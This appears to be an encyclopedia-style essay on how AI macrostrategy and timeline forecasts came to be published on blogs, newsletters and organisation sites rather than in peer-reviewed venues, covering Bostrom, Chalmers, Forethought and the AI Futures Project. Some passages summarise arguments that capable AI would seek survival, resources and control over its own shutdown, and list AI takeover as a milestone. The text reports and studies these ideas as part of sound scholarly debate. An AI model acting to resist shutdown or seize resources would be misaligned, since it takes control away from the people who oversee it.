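# Macrostrategy and forecasting writing on personal blogs, newsletters and organisation websites

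## What macrostrategy and forecasting writing is

Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-run future. Much of it now concerns choices about advanced AI, and the people who write it often also forecast when such AI will arrive and propose ways to govern it. They publish most of this work on personal blogs, in newsletters and on the websites of small research organisations. Philosophy journals have published some of it, but machine-learning, economics and policy venues have published little.

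This writing has still found influential readers. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that publishes on its own sites. On 30 September 2026 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee, and in November Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opened with his statement that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up in which AI improves AI, would come in 2027 after all. His group had set out the forecast behind that statement in a newsletter, without peer review. The questions are therefore why this writing appeared outside peer-reviewed venues and how it gained influence without them.

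### Macrostrategy, timelines, takeoff and governance

The word "macrostrategy" comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and that closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes macrostrategy as a search for "crucial considerations", which are facts or arguments that radically change which course of action looks best. He compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down.

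In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), for example, Bostrom argues that someone who wants the largest total of welfare should prioritise safety over speed. The universe holds enormous resources that could support valuable lives, and every year of delay in reaching them wastes some, which seems a strong reason to hurry. But extinction would be far worse than delay, because it would lose the whole possible future rather than a small part of it.

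One open question of this kind is whether people who care about the distant future should mainly try to prevent catastrophe or try to make the future much better if humanity survives anyway. Forethought, a research group that started in mid-2024 and calls its subject "AI macrostrategy", thinks the second aim might matter even more. The field has always covered more than AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* also worked on population ethics, game theory and the question of why we have found no aliens. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, estimates in its guide *Macrostrategy research* that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated, AI-relevant work in the field, and warns newcomers that they often won't be able to check their conclusions against reality.

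A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. One such level is what forecasters call the superhuman AI researcher, reached when an AI company would rather rely on AI systems alone to do its research than on the best human team without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's newsletter of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this to happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given it an even chance of happening before 2029.

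The biggest reason for the change was a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones.

An AI timeline forecast depends on which milestone the forecaster has in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several milestones that people discuss as "timelines": an AI with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's death. Two forecasters who name different years may therefore agree, because they are timing different milestones. Others disagree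 about the same milestone. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, or the speed at which that happens. Writers on the subject ask whether automating AI research would speed up AI progress, and by how much. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips. The first has drawn the most attention because it is the only one that needs no new hardware.

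Whether the software loop speeds up or fizzles depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. The dividing line is one doubling of software quality for each doubling of the total research effort spent so far. Suppose that doubling the effort makes AI software four times as good, which is two doublings. If AI does the research, better software adds research effort, which improves the software further, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If doubling the effort produces only half a doubling of software quality, progress slows down, even though AI does the research.

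Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) argues from past data that a feedback loop of AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, models the size and speed of the effect. Besides the returns to research, the model needs estimates of the initial speed-up from automation, how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel, and how far software can improve before it hits a limit. The two reports do not independently support each other, because both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, as Davidson and Houlden say in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of their report.

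Governance analysis covers what rules and institutions should control AI, and who should control them. Forethought's list of topics includes who should be able to give orders to an automated army, the rights of digital beings, and the prevention of dictatorship. Some of the work is closer to legislation. In August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating American AI companies.

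Older work of this kind was more abstract. Sandberg describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which rival teams race to build AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety, so hasty teams beat careful ones when the winner takes everything.

One post often does several of these things. The November update from Lifland and colleagues begins with a timeline, then discusses takeoff, and then calls for pausing frontier AI development, or at least slowing it a lot. The advice depends on the forecast, so any error in the forecast carries over to the case for urgency.

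### Forms of publication

The simplest form is the personal blog post, which one person writes, edits and publishes. In one example, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander told his regular readers about *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a story with dated events in which AI passes human level in mid-2027.

A newsletter is much like a blog with a mailing list. Substack, which hosts many newsletters, emails each post to subscribers and keeps it on a web page where readers can comment. The AI Futures Project published its November forecast this way. Alexander and Mowshowitz also run their blogs on Substack.

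Long reports on an organisation's site look more like academic papers. Davidson and Houlden's report has a formal model, a derivation, a limitations section and several appendices. These reports vary a good deal in how finished they are, and the authors sometimes say so. Davidson and colleagues call their piece on the three feedback loops a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

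An interactive model lets readers change the assumptions and see how the forecast dates change. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) came with an interactive website, aifuturesmodel.com. Readers can mistake whose forecast the default settings represent. The site first opened with forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, and several newspapers reported the resulting dates as Kokotajlo's view. The project had labelled the settings, but it still changed the default.

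Authors routinely repost their work on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites where readers vote on posts and debate them in the comments. LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that the Future of Humanity Institute helped start in November 2006. Eth and Davidson's report appears as a full paper on Forethought's website, as a newsletter post, and as a LessWrong post, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which links back to the paper. Counting such copies as separate publications would make the literature look larger than it is.

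People can write in any of these forms without a degree or an affiliation. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to enter the field to start a blog or a Substack, or to write on the forums, and says they need a PhD only for an academic career.

### Journals, conferences and preprint servers

Journals publish more slowly. An author normally submits a manuscript to one journal at a time. An editor reads it and may reject it immediately, or else asks two or three specialists for written reports. These referees stay anonymous, and at many philosophy journals they don't know who wrote the paper either. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for revisions, and a revised version usually goes back to the referees. Publication commonly takes a year from submission. If the paper is rejected, the process starts again at the next journal.

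Machine-learning researchers publish mainly through annual conferences. Everyone submits by the same deadline, within a page limit and without author names. Three or more anonymous reviewers, many of whom have submitted competing papers, score each paper, and the authors get a short period to reply. A senior researcher weighs the scores against the replies and recommends a decision. The authors receive the decision about three or four months after the deadline. The leading conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions. Anyone whose paper is rejected can revise it and submit it at the next deadline.

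Preprint servers publish papers without peer review. On arXiv, the server that physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use most, moderators check that a manuscript is recognisably scholarly and in the right subject category, but not whether it is correct. The manuscript usually goes online within days and gets a permanent identifier so that other papers can cite it. The author may or may not send it to a journal later. A preprint therefore looks like a journal article but has passed almost none of the same checks. Forethought said at its launch that it would probably publish on its own website and in arXiv papers, neither of which involves peer review.

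METR released its report on 5 November 2026, and the AI Futures Project published its revised forecast five days later. A conference would have needed until early 2027 to decide on the same text, and a journal might not have printed it until most of 2027, the year in question, was over. The authors said at the top that they had hurried, that the modelling might contain errors, and that they wanted readers to report any they found. Referees would have looked for those errors before publication, but here the checking began afterwards and was left to readers who chose to do it.

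### Median and modal year

Forecasters sum up a timeline in two different ways, and confusing them has caused a lot of trouble. The median year is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The modal year is the single year that the forecaster thinks most likely. Suppose that someone at the end of 2026 gives these chances for some milestone:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
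|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later, or never | 47% | |

The modal year in this forecast is 2027, which gets 20%, more than any other single year. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster's "most likely year" is therefore 2027, even though they think there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year.

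The median year is later than the most likely year because the distribution is skewed. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, but it could arrive very late. The many late years, each unlikely on its own, together have enough probability to make the median later.

*AI 2027* is the best-known example. *Timelines Forecast*, the scenario's technical supplement (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), forecasts when AI could do any coding task that a company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The median forecast was 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for a group of professional forecasters. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Yet all the model-based forecasts had 2027 among the most likely years, which is why the scenario has that title.

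*Comments on AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, called the scenario's title very odd, because the forecasters' medians implied that events would probably prove the warning wrong before anyone needed it. The reply was that each forecaster's modal year was roughly 2027. That is a fair defence of the story, which had to happen in some year, but a weaker defence of the title, because most people will read a year in a title as a prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

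The misunderstanding had spread by January 2026, when AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with a date from the new model and reported the difference as a change of mind. The new date was the model's output with every input set to its median, which can differ noticeably from the median of many runs with varied inputs, so it was not a median in the sense above either.

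Kokotajlo had changed his mind, though by less than such a comparison suggests. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything moved from 2028 to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years. Measured from the 2027 in the title, the shift looks like three or four years. In the invented table above, the same mistake would show a three-year delay for a forecaster who had not changed any numbers.

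## Philosophy journals as the first academic home

Arguments about human extinction appeared in academic journals well before anyone argued over median and modal years in forecasts, and most of them gave no dates. Between 2002 and 2013, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers published five papers that later writing about AI risk still draws on. The papers appeared in an online transhumanist journal, an established ethics journal, a journal of consciousness studies, a journal about minds and computers, and a policy journal.

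### Defining existential risk

The forerunner was a book, *The End of the World* by the philosopher John Leslie, published by the academic press Routledge in 1996. Leslie surveyed the ways humanity might die out and discussed the ethics of extinction. He also defended the doomsday argument. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that you think the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you count yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, you are a thousand times more likely to be among the first 100 billion if the total is 200 billion. By this reasoning, the smaller total is far more probable, so humanity will probably die out early.

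Leslie commented on a draft of *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), in which Bostrom thought the doomsday argument might be sound in theory but did not apply to our actual situation. The paper gave existential risk its usual definition, a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A world government that blocked all further progress forever would count even if nobody died, but a world war fought with conventional weapons would not, because humanity could recover from it.

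Bostrom sorted these disasters into four classes. In a "bang", a sudden catastrophe kills everyone. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation appears but achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly drifts away from everything we value. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth on his list of bangs, below the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

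He also gave his subjective opinion that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He described how one might calculate such a figure, by giving each possible disaster a probability and adding them up, but he did not do the calculation.

Bostrom gave the paper as a talk in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a group interested in nanotechnology. He then announced a draft online, in Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, asked for comments, and wondered whether it might become a white paper. It appeared instead in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an electronic journal with roots in transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. Oxford's research archive lists the paper as peer-reviewed, and Bostrom thanked several anonymous referees. Still, the journal's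 readers were already comfortable with superintelligence and uploaded minds, so they were an easier audience than the readers of most philosophy journals would have been.

### Weighing risk against delay

Bostrom published his next paper on the subject, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in *Utilitas*, a long-established journal of moral philosophy. He first estimates what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. On the estimates he uses, a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Such a computer could therefore run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and computers around all the supercluster's stars could run 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or very roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that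 a computer could have a mind, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological people per star and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom still puts safety before speed, because the stars will last for billions of years and our actions are unlikely to change the date of space settlement by more than years or decades. He concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

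He doesn't spell out the calculation, but it is short. Let *p* be the chance that humanity ever settles the supercluster, *T* the number of years the resources would last, and *D* the delay in years. If every year of settlement is worth the same, the expected value is proportional to *p* × (*T* − *D*). If *T* is one billion years and *p* is close to 1, raising *p* by one percentage point adds about 1% of the total, and a delay removes the fraction *D*/*T*. The two balance when *D* is 1% of *T*, or 10 million years. If *p* starts at one half, they balance at about 20 million years.

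The calculation no longer depends on the number of lives per second, so a reader can reject everything about simulated minds and still accept the conclusion, provided the future is long and each year of it counts equally. But if we valued each year 1% less than the year before, as economists often do in some form, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting for moral goods, so readers of *Utilitas* were more likely than most to accept that each year counts equally.

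They were also likely to know the main objection, which comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. On a "person-affecting" view, our obligations are to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Someone who never comes into existence loses nothing, so extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people already here. Bostrom estimated this loss at about 40 years for each of six billion people, or 240 billion years of life. He accepted that this, though terrible, is comparable with the losses from poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would no longer automatically come first.

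He replies that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space, for instance if medical advances halt ageing. Because technological forecasts have such a poor record, he thinks putting the chance below about 1% would be unwarranted. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could be worth an enormous amount to the people who have it.

The reply defends only part of the argument. It makes preventing extinction very important again on the person-affecting view, but it also gives a reason for speed again, since anyone who dies of old age before the breakthrough gets nothing from it. Bostrom concedes that someone with this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of everyone dying together.

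Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) made the case without assuming that humans would settle space. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second ends a history that could run for another billion years. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, about 10¹⁶ people could live lives of normal length in those years. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

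Bostrom then repeats the calculation with simulated minds, but makes a multiplication error. He starts from 10⁵² lives, allows only a 1% chance that the figure is right, and reduces the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. That comes to 10³⁰ lives, but the paper gives a hundred billion times a billion, which is 10²⁰. The journal published the paper with this mistake in it. The mistake understates his case by a factor of ten billion without harming the argument, which shows how little the argument depends on the numbers.

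With numbers this large, a tiny probability of a vast reward can outweigh anything else. Bostrom raised this problem himself in "Pascal's Mugging", a short 2009 dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises Pascal so large a reward for his wallet that handing it over has the higher expected value even if the mugger is almost certainly lying. If Pascal should keep his wallet, as most people would, then expected value alone is not enough to support the 2013 argument in its extreme form. The argument is much less vulnerable to this objection if the risk is large. Bostrom reports that people who had studied the question typically put the risk at 10–20% this century, though he notes that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

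He also gives reasons that don't depend on how many people might live in the future. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, thought we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, including the search for knowledge and our children's hopes for their own children. Extinction would end that project. People who aren't utilitarians can accept this argument, though it no longer implies that reducing existential risk should come before everything else.

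### Intelligence explosions and the goals of machines

These arguments explain why extinction would matter, but not why AI might cause it. To explain the risk from AI, philosophers had to ask whether machines could become far more capable than people and what such machines would try to do.

Chalmers, already well known for his work on consciousness, took up the first question after an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) observed that most discussion of the subject had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities. He thought the subject might have put academics off by being so speculative, and he wanted to give them a version they could examine.

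He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

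Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build others.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine we should eventually be able to copy, and that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, people deliberately trying to produce it should be able to as well. For the second, he argues that people can usually improve a technology once it works. He notes that some methods don't allow this. Biological reproduction, for example, creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Computer programs and learning algorithms do seem open to improvement.

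The third premise is the hardest. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He explains that this could fail if, for example, a 10% gain in one generation produces a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains never stop, but they compound to only about 21%, so there is no explosion. Chalmers argues that the thesis is plausible but doesn't estimate anything. Forethought's models of an intelligence explosion depend on much the same question, which Forethought tries to answer with data on past research.

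Earlier writers had forecast superhuman or human-level machines for 2000, 2021 and 2030. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which he said made the prediction conservative but still interesting. He would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100, though his argument does not depend on either guess.

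The journal printed 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four who fully expected an intelligence explosion, eleven or so who were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and seven thorough ones. He was only partly satisfied, because four of the seven thorough sceptics had rejected the conclusion without saying which premise was false. Still, he had brought the subject to a new audience. The Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations for Chalmers's paper.

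The second question was what goals a superintelligent machine would have. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), published in *Minds and Machines*, defends two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi.

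Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This is his answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would realise that such a goal is pointless. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We might call this man irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, there may be moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, and a machine might still plan superbly without grasping them. David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act would also support the thesis, though Bostrom argues that he doesn't need it.

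According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different final goals will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists survival, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate pi could calculate more digits with more computers, and it can't calculate any if someone switches it off. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources a machine acquires. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32, as long as nothing else served its goal better.

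Bostrom qualifies both claims. The first is about which goals are possible, and he doesn't infer from it how likely any of them is. The second has exceptions, since a machine with powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding, and one with access to good advice might not need more intelligence. Together the claims show that we can't assume a superintelligent machine would be kind or would leave us alone, but they don't show how probable a disaster is.

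Philosophers have since looked for weak points in both this argument and Chalmers's. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Ratio*, argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction of an explosion requires general intelligence, which would presumably include the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis requires only skill at achieving goals. If so, the two premises don't combine into a valid argument. A defender can answer that skill at designing better machines is enough for an explosion, and Chalmers had already restated his argument in terms of such specific abilities.

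By 2025 the subject had moved from the edges of the discipline into *Philosophical Studies*, a leading general philosophy journal, which carried several papers on it in that year's volume. David Thorstad argued that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on assumptions about growth that its defenders, Chalmers among them, have not adequately supported. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test instrumental convergence on agents with randomly chosen desires. He found some tendency to preserve their desires and keep options open, but not the rest of Bostrom's list, and concluded that the result supports Bostrom's fear only weakly. Elliott Thornley proved theorems suggesting that agents who meet a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to control whether anyone shuts them down. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that AI could also bring about an existential catastrophe gradually, through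 many smaller harms that wear down society's ability to recover. The papers still dealt more with premises and theorems than with when these events might happen.

### Why these arguments suited philosophy journals

A philosophy referee can judge most of what matters in these papers by reasoning alone, checking whether the definitions are clear, whether the conclusion follows and whether the author has missed an obvious objection. None of the five papers reports an experiment, and none needed one. Chalmers says that setting out speculative claims as premises and conclusions lets opponents see exactly what they must deny.

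Philosophy journals were also open to far-fetched examples. Philosophers had been arguing since 1984 about Parfit's thought experiments on nuclear war and on a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so a machine that counts grains of sand was not unusual. Philosophers use such examples to separate two ideas that normally go together, though an engineer might see them as science fiction.

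The authors also chose claims that didn't depend on details they couldn't know. Bostrom's argument needed the future to be very large, but not any particular size. Chalmers's argument could be right even if his timing was off by a century. The *Minds and Machines* paper is mainly about what kinds of mind are possible and what they would have reason to do. Such arguments lose almost no value during a year of refereeing, whereas a forecast about the next year would be out of date by the time it was published.

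Forecasts depend on details that these authors left vague. Whether doubling research effort more or less than doubles software quality is an empirical question, which ethicists have no particular skill at checking. The numbers that journals did print, such as Bostrom's 25% and Chalmers's guess about 2100, appear as personal opinions outside the main argument. Journals don't publish their rejections, so this is an inference from what they printed, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

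Advice to particular actors was also rare, and the 2002 paper is the main exception. In it, Bostrom recommended more money for tracking asteroids and argued that countries might have to use force, as a last resort, against a state that insisted on developing uncontrolled nanotechnology. He also proposed slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up the ones that protect against them. By 2013, in the journal *Global Policy*, he offered mainly a rule of thumb, which was to maximise the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This gives governments a goal but leaves them to work out which policies would achieve it.

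Bostrom was still dissatisfied with how academia handled the subject. In 2002 he complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. In 2013 he blamed this neglect partly on a lack of suitable research methods, and warned that extra money might go to minor risks that established disciplines already knew how to study.

### Two institutes at Oxford

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute faced the same pressure inside a university. In its early years the institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg recalls that they felt strongly constrained to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Some of that work was done to satisfy grants. For example, a European project on the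 ethics of human enhancement helped pay for time on questions the staff cared about more.

Books gave these philosophers more room than journal articles. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that included the two theses from his 2012 paper. Toby Ord, another philosopher at the institute, published *The Precipice* in 2020 for a wide audience and included his own estimates of the main risks.

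The institute also issued its own technical reports, which didn't need a journal's approval. These included Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 "roadmap" for copying a human brain into a computer, and a short 2015 report by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord on how to define existential risk, which a philosophy journal could plausibly have taken. Other work went to science journals, including a paper in *Nature* by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark that set an upper limit on the likelihood of certain cosmic disasters. The choice of venue depended a good deal on the kind of claim.

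The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018 and has since closed, stayed closer to ordinary academic practice. Its philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources, and they circulated their results as working papers before submitting them to journals. The working papers included an economic model of growth and existential risk by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The institute employed critics as well as supporters. Thorstad was a research fellow there before he published his case against the intelligence explosion.

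The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. In its own statement, Oxford thanked the researchers and called the decision difficult but did little to explain it, as Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024) remarked.

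Sandberg, writing from the institute's side, describes a group that wanted to move fast inside a faculty with rigid rules, and says it was almost impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. It took 308 emails to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account, and an administrator made that number a unit called "the Oxford". The governance team had left the university in 2021 to escape such restrictions. But Sandberg also admits that the institute neglected university politics, misjudged how colleagues would take some of its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

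The closure therefore doesn't show that philosophers had rejected the ideas, and the 2025 papers suggest they hadn't. But the closure did remove the place where people could write a journal article, a popular book and an unrefereed report about the same problem as part of one university job. Forethought took up much of the agenda later that year and used its own website as a main outlet.

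## Why machine-learning venues did not publish it

The three biggest general machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have published some of the research that forecasters of AI progress rely on. But the long reports that combine data with personal judgment to estimate when superhuman AI will arrive have mostly appeared only on their authors' websites.

Reviewers might have rejected these reports, the authors might never have submitted them, or the conferences might have had no category for them. Checking such a report against the conferences' written criteria helps to tell these explanations apart.

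### A timelines report under review

*Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, is a good test case. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when AI will match a company's best engineer at any coding task. For 2026, NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge a paper's originality, significance, quality and clarity.

The supplement would probably meet NeurIPS's standard for originality, which doesn't require a new method. A new way of framing a problem or a new combination of existing techniques can be enough. Lifland and Jurkovic combine a trend in AI's measured abilities with estimates of how long the remaining obstacles will take to overcome, and this combination could qualify.

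Significance is harder to judge. Reviewers consider whether researchers or practitioners are likely to use the results or build on them. Journalists used the forecast, but a reviewer who designs learning algorithms might see nothing in it to build on.

The supplement would be weakest on quality. Under the guidelines, theoretical analysis can support a claim without experiments. But several of the supplement's inputs are the forecasters' own estimates, and Lifland's median was two years later than Jurkovic's. A reviewer could not tell which was right. Lifland acknowledged the uncertainty by giving a very wide 80% range, and reviewers following the guidelines would credit that. But they would also have to judge whether the evidence supports the claims, and a range that wide is compatible with almost any view of the subject.

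To meet the NeurIPS standard for clarity, a paper should give enough detail for an expert to reproduce its results. Timeline models do fairly well on this. Anyone can rerun the AI Futures Project's later model on its website with different inputs, though this checks only the arithmetic, not the judgments behind the inputs. Reviewers also have to say whether a paper is complete or still in progress. They would probably judge the project's November 2026 forecast incomplete, since its authors admitted they had hurried.

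The conference format is another obstacle. ICML's 2024 call for position papers allowed eight pages and hid authors' names from reviewers, as it did for ordinary papers. Authors can usually add appendices, but reviewers don't have to read them and so might miss much of the case in a report with long derivations. Anonymity is also more awkward for a paper that gives named people's forecasts than for one about an algorithm. Lifland and Jurkovic could have called themselves forecasters A and B, but then reviewers couldn't have considered their forecasting records. Posting the report online first would not usually have disqualified it, because these conferences allow preprints.

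NeurIPS also lets authors label a paper "Concept & Feasibility", a category for highly novel ideas that are too big to validate in a single paper. The claims still need strong support, and the guidelines treat partially supported ideas as workshop material. The criteria don't rule out forecasts, but one that depends heavily on personal judgment would be hard to get accepted.

### Forecasting research with new data

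Two kinds of forecasting research did get through peer review, and both offered new data. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 352 of them answered a survey. Taken together, their answers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

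"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" reported survey results that a referee could check without judging what would happen in the 2060s. The paper described its questions, sample and response rate, and its main finding was what researchers believed. It also showed how much their answers depended on the question. The estimate rose from 45 years to 122 when the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

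Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, ran further rounds of the survey. It published the 2022 results, from 738 researchers, on its own website. The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers and forecast a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous round had. AI Impacts released the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024, and they appeared in the same journal in 2025. AI Impacts had published very similar research with and without peer review, which suggests that whether to seek peer review was at least partly its own choice.

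The other exception is METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, released in March 2025. NeurIPS accepted it later that year under a title that added the word "software". METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then ran AI models from 2019 onwards on the same tasks. The reviewers therefore had human timings, experimental results and a new way to measure progress. The paper also extrapolates its trend, but a reviewer could distrust the extrapolation and still value the measurements.

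Lifland and Jurkovic used the same trend in *Timelines Forecast* about two weeks after METR released it. A leading conference later published METR's measurements, but the forecast of superhuman coding appeared only on a website.

### Position-paper tracks

Until 2024, a paper that argued for a view without reporting a new result had no obvious place at ICML or NeurIPS. ICML then opened a track for position papers, explaining in its call for papers that many important contributions "do not fit the typical mold" of a conference paper. The suggested topics included the concerns of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. ICML asked reviewers to judge whether a view deserved more attention, even if they disagreed with it.

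ICML's position paper track was small, with 75 papers in 2024 compared with more than 2,600 in the main track, according to the conference's fact sheet.

NeurIPS followed in 2025 with its own position paper track. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, by the track's chairs, Engelhardt and Gorman, reports 657 submissions. NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 that remained after withdrawals and early rejections. The organisers give the acceptance rate as about 8%, but it is about 6% if all submissions are counted. They deliberately accepted few papers so that each would get more attention, and they acknowledged rejecting papers with high scores. According to NeurIPS, about 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, and the resulting delays caused some authors to miss the deadline for submitting rejected papers elsewhere.

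For 2026 the organisers put more weight on how well authors argued and supported their positions. Submissions rose to 969. In June, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it was rejecting 178 of them without review for apparently breaking a rule that people must write the papers largely themselves. It asked for proof that another 123 complied with the rule.

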